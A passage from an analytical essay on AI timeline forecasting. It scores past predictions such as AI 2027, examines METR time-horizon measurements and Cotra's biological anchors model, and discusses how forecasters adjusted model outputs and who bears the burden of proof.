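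The 65% depends on choices the graders made. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, mainly because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the published graph, which contained an error. The lowest grade was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start, not because the speedup had since grown slowly.

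Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded the scenario again in August, in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and put progress at 70 to 90% of its pace. This grade isn't fully comparable with the earlier one, because the AI Futures Project had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had gone badly, and some computing predictions. The scenario's section on mid-2026 was also less accurate than its numerical predictions. In that section, China's government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power, but Lifland and his colleagues found no sign of this. They also judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had reached the security level of the scenario's leading company.

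Then, in November, the measure with the worst grade moved ahead of schedule. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

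This evidence is weaker than the gradings because outsiders can't check most of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, citing confidentiality. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The five-month lead depends on METR's central estimate, and it would shrink or disappear if the true figure were near the bottom of the range.

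Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, had a different pattern of errors. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists several of them. The scenario had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. Kokotajlo also expected a rise in AI-made propaganda, which did not appear.

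### Promises and bets

People who build AI have made some of the worst forecasts of overly fast progress. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by September. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a sceptic's essay from late 2025, reports that he later defended the prediction as true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, then limited the claim to many of their teams when pressed. According to the same essay, Elon Musk has said every year since about 2018 that Tesla's cars were roughly a year from full autonomy.

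In 2024 Musk also predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, which *2025 in AI predictions* judges mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025, meaning an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. The company did not achieve this. These forecasters were predicting their own projects, as Ford was with its driverless cars, and some had an incentive to impress investors.

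Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 can soon be checked as well. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives it about a 6% chance of coming true, using a more precise definition of powerful AI than Anthropic's.

Two forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list of unsolved questions in mathematics, show how much the deadline affects a forecaster's score. An AI researcher who posts as Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve one in 2025, but none did. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* also gave a 60% chance, though for AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. In November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the problems. The proof, which first ran to 17.4 million lines, is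 written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

If the proof stands, McLau's deadline was about a year too early and the panel's was about 14 years later than necessary. But under the logarithmic rule, McLau's penalty is $-\ln0.4\approx0.92$ and the panel's is $-\ln0.6\approx0.51$. Like Kott and Perconti's rule, the logarithmic rule adds no penalty to a forecast of the form "by 2040" when the event comes early.

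### Metaculus moved later, then stopped

According to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, the Metaculus median for AGI, which had fallen to 2040 by May 2022, was 2030 by early 2025 and 2033 by the end of that year. The essay treats this later shift as forecasters postponing the date. As a joke, it extrapolates a slip of three years per year to a median of 2057 by 2033, and it agrees that the extrapolation is ridiculous. Metaculus's own list of questions showed a median of October 2032 in late July 2026, so the slip had not continued.

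A consistent forecaster should expect some slippage. The invented forecast at the start of this reference gives a 4% chance by the end of 2027 and has its median at the end of 2036. If 2027 ends without the milestone, the new median is the date where the original curve reaches 52%, because half of the remaining 96% lies before it. That is nearly a year after the old median, even though the forecaster has learned only that the milestone hasn't arrived. Waiting could account for about a year of Metaculus's slip in 2025. The rest came from forecasters changing their minds, and nobody can say whether they were right to do so until AGI arrives.

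### What a time horizon can and can't measure

To measure a time horizon, METR gives AI systems a large set of tasks that people have also done, and records how long the people took. It then fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If $P$ is the chance of success at a task that takes a person time $t$,

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta\,\log_2\frac{h}{t},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls off. Finding $h$ accurately requires plenty of tasks longer than $h$ as well as shorter ones. By spring 2026 the best systems could do nearly everything in METR's set, and METR warned in May that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

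Suppose only five informative tasks are left, each of which takes people about 24 hours, and $\beta=0.6$. An AI system's estimated horizon is 38 hours if it solves three of them and 15 hours if it solves two. One task therefore changes the estimate by a factor of two and a half, which is more than five months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may also not be equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are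 tenfold increases. A trend fitted across the easier range will make progress there look faster than it was.

In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but AI does worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

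A similar gap appears in real work. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete the company's internal research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Yet in May, METR had already measured an 80% horizon of about three hours, meaning an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person that long.

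In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He also says the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts imply.

Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two pairs of figures suggests that he is right about the 80% horizon but that the 50% horizon tells another story. Taking the middle of the shorter band as 2.8 hours, the estimates are:

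| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming reliable at shorter ones. The calculation is rough because a curve through two points always fits, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. But it shows how people can disagree about whether the same agents' progress is on trend. A company that wants to replace its engineers probably cares more about the horizon at a success rate of 80% or higher.

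### Why accurate scores don't settle the date

Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, could agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive. Erdil thinks high scores are weaker evidence than Lifland does that AI is close to doing real jobs. Epoch AI uses the two as an example of how someone can expect transformative AI to arrive late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the 2025 results about as well as people who expected them later.

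The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views on long-term dangers, including those from AI. If the more worried and less worried participants forecast the scores equally well, the scores are about equally likely under either group's view (a likelihood ratio near 1).

Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. RE-Bench was built to track AI research, but its tasks have quick, clear feedback and seldom require handling several things at once, unlike research on a codebase of millions of lines. Revenue is a closer measure of usefulness, because customers pay for what helps them, and even AI Digest's forecasters were too low on revenue by almost half. That is evidence against the view that AI is impressive in tests and useless elsewhere, but it doesn't establish how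 much revenue, or how high a score, corresponds to a transformed economy.

### What a uniform delay would have done

In 2021 Hypermind's forecasters expected scores on MATH of 12.7% in 2022 and 21% in 2023. If they had delayed these forecasts by a year to be careful, they would have forecast 12.7% for 2023 and missed the actual 69.6% by 57 points instead of 49. The same delay would have made the superforecasters' olympiad forecast eleven years late instead of ten. Lower forecasts would also have made four of the five benchmark medians in AI Digest's survey less accurate, along with the revenue forecast.

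*AI 2027* would have been more accurate with later dates. Delaying its events by a year would have put the start of its takeoff almost exactly where the February grading put it, but would have made its revenue predictions less accurate. METR's November estimate suggests that, by then, a year's delay would have been too long for the predictions about AI-driven research. Almost any delay would have made Musk's and Taelin's dates more accurate.

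So the case for a delay depends on how a forecaster arrived at her date. If she extended a measured trend, this record gives her no reason to slow it down, and doing so can make the forecast worse, as it did for the spring 2026 panel. If she wrote a scenario in which many things have to go quickly, or described her own company's plans, the record gives her a good reason to add time. Most timeline forecasts combine a trend with a guess about how high the measure must go before AI can do the real job. The scored forecasts are good evidence about the trend but very little about the guess. OpenAI's 80% horizon of a quarter of an hour bears on the guess, and would justify some delay there.

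## Two models whose authors adjusted the result: biological anchors and AI Futures

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors and the AI Futures Project's models both extend a trend until it reaches a guessed requirement. Cotra allowed for her doubts when choosing the inputs, so her median of about 2050 already includes the adjustment. Lifland and his colleagues at AI Futures publish their model's output alongside their own forecasts, which makes most of their adjustments easier to measure.

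### How Cotra reached 2050

Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy and posted it in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*. According to Epoch AI's summary, the report treats computing power as a key bottleneck to AI progress. The forecast date therefore depends on when somebody can afford enough computation to train a transformative system.

Cotra used analogies with biology to estimate how much computation is enough. Several of her anchors start from the human brain and differ in how far ahead the AI must learn to plan, from seconds to years. The most demanding anchor adds up the computation done by all animals' brains over the course of evolution. She gave each anchor a weight and left 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low.

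She then estimated how fast effective compute would grow. This is the computation available for training, multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. If growth is constant, finding the date is a matter of division. Suppose a transformative system needs $R$ operations, the largest system so far needed $C$, and effective compute multiplies by $g$ each year. The wait in years is

$$T=\frac{\log_{10}(R/C)}{\log_{10}g}.$$

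GPT-3, the most advanced AI in 2020, took about $10^{23}$ operations to train, and Scott Alexander estimates that transformative AI would take about twelve orders of magnitude more. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude, reaching that level takes $12/0.556\approx21.6$ years. Cotra's full model is more complicated and gives later dates, but this division is good enough for comparing growth rates.

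Cotra's model gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) rounds the median to 2050 and recalls that the model's figures were close to her all-things-considered view. The difference between the model's figures and her view therefore shows almost no conservative adjustment.

### Where Cotra used judgment

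The clearest judgment call was the estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was the OpenAI study that Davidson also used, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system halved about every 16 months. A second source covered six fields, and a colleague's summary of it suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

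She then lengthened the halving time, which slows the assumed progress and makes the forecast later. She reasoned that researchers in these studies had worked directly on narrow problems with clear benchmarks, while nobody could do the same for a transformative system because nobody had trained one. Such a system might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision and language. She told readers that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some of them would prefer to adjust the figure in the other direction.

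Alexander gives her resulting rate of improvement as 30% a year. This corresponds to a halving time of

$$12\times\frac{\ln2}{\ln1.3}\approx32\text{ months},$$

which is twice as long as in her main source, though still within the range from the second.

The 10% probability she gave to all the anchors being too low also made the median date later. If that 10% contributes nothing before mid-century, the full 50% needed to reach the median must come from the other 90%, so the median falls in the year when the anchors alone give a probability of $0.5/0.9$, or about 56%.

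The weights on the anchors affected the result less than one might expect. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*). But Alexander reports that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours to days, barely changes the result.

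Cotra also published alternative settings. Simon and Vasco list a median of 2040 for her aggressive estimate and 2090 for her conservative one, where "conservative" again means later. Karnofsky defended the exercise in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, and a range of fifty years between medians does look more like a bound than a prediction. Measurements made after 2020 suggest that the range may still have started too late.

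### An error in one growth rate

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's February 2026 post-mortem on Astral Codex Ten, compares the report's growth rates with later figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how far the price of computation would fall. She did not account for training runs getting longer, so she somewhat underestimated the growth in physical computing power. Her large error was on algorithms, which improved 3-fold a year rather than the 1.3-fold she assumed. Altogether, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she projected.

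Putting different rates into the division shows how much each mistake matters.

| Assumption | Halving time for algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 32 months | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| Her main source without the shading | 16 months | 4.7-fold | 18.0 |
| Epoch AI's rate for algorithms only | 7.6 months | 8.3-fold | 13.0 |
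| Epoch AI's rates for everything | 7.6 months | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

Cotra's adjustment accounts for about three and a half of the ten years between the top and bottom rows of the table. The study she used accounts for another five, because algorithms at the frontier of AI improved about twice as fast as it implied. Physical computing power accounts for the rest.

Alexander's explanation is that matching the 2012 system was an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the easy improvements. Frontier AI was harder and left more room for improvement. So Cotra was right that a narrow benchmark might be a poor guide to transformative AI, but she adjusted for this in the wrong direction. Her argument for slower progress was sensible, which is a reason to be wary of adjusting an input on such an argument alone when no data show the direction of the error.

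In 2023, Davidson published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into it, the date became 2030. That is earlier than Cotra's aggressive median, and in her original model, a date that early had a chance of less than 10%.

Researchers can measure growth rates, but transformative AI hasn't arrived, so 2050 could still be right. Alexander's view that the 2050s "no longer" seem plausible relies on newer forecasts, and he isn't a neutral judge of them because he helped write *AI 2027*.

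Two critics of the report had seen part of the problem. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that a complicated-looking model could depend on one or two vague guesses, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than the report assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for important inputs instead of ranges. In the crude division, letting growth vary between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold would have spread the arrival dates over ten years. Cotra could have expressed her doubt about algorithms with such a range, without deciding whether to adjust the rate up or down.

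### Did the answer come first?

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure might have largely decided Cotra's answer in advance. In that case, a better figure for algorithms would not have helped, because Cotra would have changed other inputs until the date sounded reasonable. The commenter meant ordinary motivated thinking, not deceit.

A reply, apparently from Alexander, was that Cotra had little freedom to do this, because there was only one suitable study of algorithmic progress and nearly everything else in the model turned out to be about right. According to the reply, her forecast would still have been far too late if she had rounded the study's figure towards faster progress. That depends on how far she rounded it, since she doubled the study's halving time of 16 months, and dividing it by two instead would have given 8 months, very close to the 7.6 months that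 Epoch AI's rate implies.

The commenter answered with Cotra's 2022 update, which shortened her median from 2050 to 2040. She attributed this largely to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" rather than to events. The update contained about five changes, and none of them simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. This is a good answer to the claim that she had little freedom, because it shows that reasonable people could get a date ten years earlier from much the same model. The hypothesis that social pressure led her to the later date remains unproven. As the commenter admits, it is very hard to test, and Cotra's revision came before ChatGPT made short timelines more respectable.

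Yudkowsky has been harsher. *Bio Anchors*, an online digest of the dispute, paraphrases his earlier complaint that Cotra's median was exactly what the writer Charles Platt's rule would predict, namely that forecasters always put AI thirty years away. In December 2025 Yudkowsky charged that Open Philanthropy had reached its late median by invalid reasoning. One defence was that comparing medians makes disagreements about timelines look more extreme than they are. Suppose AGI arrives by 2036, to which Cotra gave about 15%. Someone who gave it 60% would beat her under the logarithmic scoring rule by

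$$\ln\frac{0.60}{0.15}\approx1.39,$$

which is the same advantage as one correct forecast of a four-to-one long shot made at fair odds. That is worth having, but it would hardly settle who is the better forecaster.

This defence addresses the forecast's accuracy, but Yudkowsky was criticising the reasoning behind it, and there the evidence is mixed. Cotra disclosed her adjustment, gave her grounds for it and invited readers to change it, which someone protecting an answer would not do. Her later median, in 2022, was also only eighteen years away, which doesn't fit Platt's rule well. However, the judgment calls described above mostly pushed the date later, and she had put the least work into the input that mattered most.

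Social influence can also move forecast dates earlier. The AI Futures Project is unusually frank about this in its published history of Lifland's medians. In 2021 his median for transformative AI was 2060, and he generally assumed that people interested in AI safety were biased towards short timelines or selected for them. His median for AGI moved from 2038 in January 2024 to 2035 by the middle of that year, which he attributes at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines.

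His medians moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. Well-calibrated forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so this run suggests that his starting point was too late. The evidence is weaker than it would be if the five revisions were independent, because the same rapid progress in language models caused several of them.

### The AI Futures Project's adjustments

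The table compares the project's model outputs with the forecasts its members published. "Expert-level AI" here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecaster and date | Quantity | Model output | Published view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder, median | December 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder, median | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
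| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Lifland, January 2026 | Expert-level AI, median | About mid-2036 | January 2035 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated Coder, median | Late 2029 | The same, with a wider range |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder by January 2035 | Nearly 90% | 80% |
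| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder, median | Not adjusted | One month earlier |

Lifland gave two main reasons for his December 2025 adjustment to the result of the AI Futures Project's model. He expected the model to have limitations and mistakes that nobody had found. He also thought a shortage of good training data might slow AI progress, whereas the model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms.

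He said he was making a smaller allowance for unknown mistakes because the group had tested the new model much more thoroughly. The total adjustment was about a year and a half, the same as in April if "2030" means mid-2030. As a share of the wait the model predicted, it fell from about 42% to 33%, and part of it was now an allowance for data.

Lifland moved the 90th percentile by 23 years, far more than the median, while keeping a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027. His adjustment is therefore much closer to mixing in a sceptical forecast than to adding a delay.

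Lifland moved the date for expert-level AI earlier, to allow for automation outside software research. His two adjustments together cut the time between the medians for an Automated Coder and expert-level AI from about five and a half years to two and a half. He also raised the chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. He thought unknown mistakes probably made the model too fast in this later stage as well, but that the known omissions mattered more. His forecast therefore has coding automated later than in the model, but faster progress after that.

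In December 2025, Kokotajlo's intuition was that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model, which had already made his timelines longer. He wrote that caution should push him towards "somewhat longer timelines", but that some private information pushed him towards shorter ones. He kept the median and widened the range, with a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of still no AGI in 2050. Trusting the model was already the conservative choice for him, so a further delay would have been a second adjustment in the same direction.

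### What Halstead's cuts imply

In August 2026 Brendan Halstead felt that the model's probabilities were too confident and reduced them, as the AI Futures Project reports. His cuts can be turned into a weight $w$ on a forecast in which no Automated Coder arrives before 2035. The two dates give

$$(1-w)\times0.70=0.60,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w\approx14\%,$$

$$(1-w)\times0.90=0.80,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w\approx11\%.$$

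The two weights are close enough that one sceptical scenario can account for both cuts, though Halstead didn't describe his adjustment this way. If the scenario allows a 1% chance each year instead of none, the weights rise only to about 15% and 12%. In effect, he gave about a one-in-eight chance that the model's forecast was much too early.

A weight of $w=14\%$ moves the median only slightly, to the date when the model's cumulative probability reaches $0.5/0.86$, or about 58%. That date is still before January 2030.

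He also listed known reasons for moving the forecast either way. Early test results put the AI model Claude Opus 5 level with human experts at "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, on tasks with checkable answers. He took this as a sign that an Automated Coder might arrive sooner, and he expected spending on computing to be higher than in the forecasting model. But problems with alignment or reliable reasoning might make AI systems less useful as programmers. The remaining "unknown unknowns" were the only factor that he said simply should move the median later.

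Halstead put his doubts about the period after the Automated Coder into the simulation itself. In three-quarters of the runs, he capped the time to expert-level AI at two, five or ten years, to allow for AI speeding up hardware research. In a quarter of the runs, he also set a minimum of six months, in case some steps have to happen one after another. Readers can dispute either rule much more easily than a general feeling that the model is too fast.

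### Caution inside the AI Futures model

The published adjustments don't capture all the group's caution, because its members also choose conservative inputs, as Cotra did. In the original model, Lifland gave a 45% probability to time horizons growing exponentially, 45% to faster growth and 10% to slower growth. He told Filan, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that faster growth had seemed more likely to him, but he wasn't sure how much evidence supported it and many people disagreed. He gave it the same weight as exponential growth as a concession to them. In the newer model, he gives faster growth 90%.

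The August 2026 update shows how much an input can matter. The group had started to forecast the Automated Coder partly from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In the simple version of this method, the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 when the milestone arrives. The wait is then

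$$5\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx21\text{ months},$$

which points to about May 2028.

Kokotajlo's doubling time of 5 months was longer than his evidence suggested. Surveys of Anthropic's employees showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. After the group corrected for an unusually capable model in the later survey, this implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who had the impression that it was longer. With 3.5 months, the wait would have been about 15 months, so his deference delayed the date by about half a year. He then moved the model's output one month earlier.

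Kokotajlo may well have been right to defer. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and the surveys sampled different kinds of people, since the first covered only heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool. But anyone who compared only his model's output with his published view would conclude that he had moved his forecast earlier, when the net effect of these two choices was to make it later.

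The group's other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and it also includes a deliberate slowdown. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters used five to seven times a year because they expected growth to slow. All three methods, including the older one based on time horizons, gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for slightly more confidence, but it is a fairly weak reason because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift estimates.

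### Was Lifland's first adjustment right?

Lifland wrote in December that his instinct in April 2025 had been to push the forecast back because of unknown unknowns, "and I'm glad I did". By then, 2030 looked more accurate to him than December 2028. People had also found several mistakes in the original model, and the important ones had made its dates too early.

Some of them came from a long critique in June 2025 by titotal, a computational physicist who went through the model's code. One of the critique's main targets was the curve for faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take

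$$\frac{4.5}{1-0.9}=45\text{ months},$$

so the curve becomes infinite in about January 2029, however low the time horizon is at the start and however high the requirement. A Reddit user replaced the starting horizon of 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035. The model also used exactly 10% in every run, with no uncertainty, which is the same fault that Hobbhahn had found in Cotra's model.

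Titotal also objected that the model implied a much larger recent speedup of AI research than its authors believed had occurred. A model that overstates past speedups is likely to exaggerate future ones. The authors had described fitting a curve to scores on a research benchmark, but the simulation used dates they had chosen by judgment.

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding errors and agreed to correct several of them, but defended the basic idea of accelerating growth. Lifland argues that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so its time horizon must at some point become infinite. He also thinks that going from a 100-year task to a 500-year task requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. Titotal replied that with the median inputs, the horizon would eventually go from a thousand years of work to ten thousand in about five weeks, and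 asked what could cause such a jump. Lifland's argument makes some acceleration plausible in the long run, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, both of which affect the forecast date.

Titotal's critique supports a wider forecast more than a later one. It presents six curves that are defensible on the same data and reach the authors' requirements anywhere from 2026 to never. The group at first said the critique didn't significantly change its overall median, then added that the resulting corrections plausibly might. By July 2025, Lifland had moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

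The replacement model of December 2025 moved the forecast date for the superhuman coder much further. With median inputs, it gave December 2031, compared with January 2027 for the closest version of the old model. The group broke down this difference of about five years.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speedup from AI tools before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
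| Limits on computing power for experiments | 1 year |
| New estimates of inputs, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |

The two-year change came partly from a bug and partly from a hidden assumption that better algorithms never get harder to find. Only about 0.6 years of it came from time horizons growing more slowly than the group had predicted. Lifland was therefore right to suspect that the model contained mistakes, and the ones his group corrected had on balance made its forecast too early. That is evidence for his adjustment, although critics who think a date is too early will naturally find more mistakes of that kind.

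The comparison is between an old model and a newer one by the same group, so it isn't evidence about when a superhuman coder will arrive. The group soon had to correct the newer model in the other direction. Progress in time horizons was faster than the group had expected, and in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought the milestone required a time horizon of one year rather than three.

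These revisions weaken the case that 2030 has proved a better forecast than December 2028. Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date doesn't directly support the old model, because a superhuman coder is somewhat more demanding than an Automated Coder. But it does mean that a member of the same team could again take December 2028 seriously. In August, Lifland nevertheless repeated, almost word for word, the paragraph about being glad of his adjustment. In the same update, the AI Futures Project calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the pace of *AI 2027*. That gives December 2028 some further support, although AI's speedup of research was lagging further behind the scenario than most other measures.

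If a superhuman coder arrives before about October 2029, the old model's median will have been closer than Lifland's; otherwise, his will have been. The result may still be hard to interpret, because the old model assumed no government slowdown, and since August 2026 the group has forecast only what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A law that delayed the milestone until 2031 would make Lifland's date look better without showing that he had been right about unknown mistakes in the model.

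## Who has to prove what: the dispute over the default forecast

When Cotra and Lifland were unsure about an input, they mostly chose the value that gave a later date. That is reasonable if slow progress is the default and anyone forecasting faster progress has to justify it. In 2026 several writers argued about whether slow progress should still be the default.

### The burden on early dates

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects AGI soon. Its argument has three premises:

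1. People should base big decisions on studies that have survived criticism and replication, not on intuitions, opinions or anecdotes.
2. The case for early dates rests on stories, on models built from their authors' guesses, and on measurements of something narrower than general intelligence.
3. AGI would be so far beyond today's AI that a forecast of it soon is an extraordinary claim.

The author concludes that early forecasts don't justify drastic action or large amounts of charitable funding.

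The author illustrates the complaint about models with an example from city politics. When politicians propose a railway, supporters and opponents each publish a forecast, and each side can get the result it wants by adjusting how many drivers will switch to trains. The example fairly describes the freedom modellers have, and the corrections to the *AI 2027* model support it. But a forecast that AGI is fifty years away also depends on someone's guesses, and no replicated study supports it. Applying premise 1 evenly therefore leaves the reader with no forecast. To get a late one, the reader has to add premise 3, which assumes the disputed default.

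The complaint about measurements is harder to answer. METR's tasks cover a limited range of work, mostly coding, where a computer can often check the answer. The author argues that rapid progress on these tasks is no evidence of progress in other fields, or even in real programming jobs. "No evidence" is too strong, but nobody knows how high METR's measure must go before AI can do that work.

A commenter replied that weak evidence is still evidence. The author answered that a creationist could say the same about the existence of life. The two cases differ in their likelihood ratios. Complex life is unsurprising if evolution is true, so its existence gives little support to a designer. Longer time horizons are at least somewhat more probable if AGI is near than if it is far off, so they are evidence that it is near, even if the ratio is small.

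### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy but doubt that it will do so quickly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compared AI in scale to the Industrial Revolution and said that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics.

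The case for slow change rests on how earlier technologies spread. An invention affects the economy only after companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations change how they work. Each stage takes time, and regulation can add more. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. If AI follows the same path, a jump in what models can do won't produce a matching jump in the economy.

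Recent economic figures fit this account but hardly favour it over the other view. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* reported that the journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their view of the labour market because economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. Someone who expects an Automated Coder in 2029 would also have expected an ordinary economy in early 2026.

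Narayanan's keynote attaches a condition to the framework. It holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI systems start improving themselves. That makes it a conditional forecast, like the output of a model that assumes a trend continues. Suppose the framework gives a 10% chance of a transformed economy within ten years, while a discontinuity would raise the chance to 80%. If the discontinuity itself has a 30% chance, the overall probability is

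$$0.7\times10\%+0.3\times80\%=31\%.$$

(These figures are invented.) Most of the 31% comes from the discontinuity, so someone who accepts the whole framework still needs to estimate how likely the framework is to break down.

Narayanan takes self-improvement seriously but says he isn't very worried about it, because he thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Naam gives a more quantitative reason for doubt, based on something people could measure. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be the next to do so.

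But the companies hold the best measurements, such as the redacted evidence behind METR's November study of Anthropic. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned that study, which appeared about two weeks before the company's planned stock market launch, at which it hoped to be valued at $1.4 trillion. This leaves Narayanan's condition without an independent test, though it doesn't make METR's estimate wrong.

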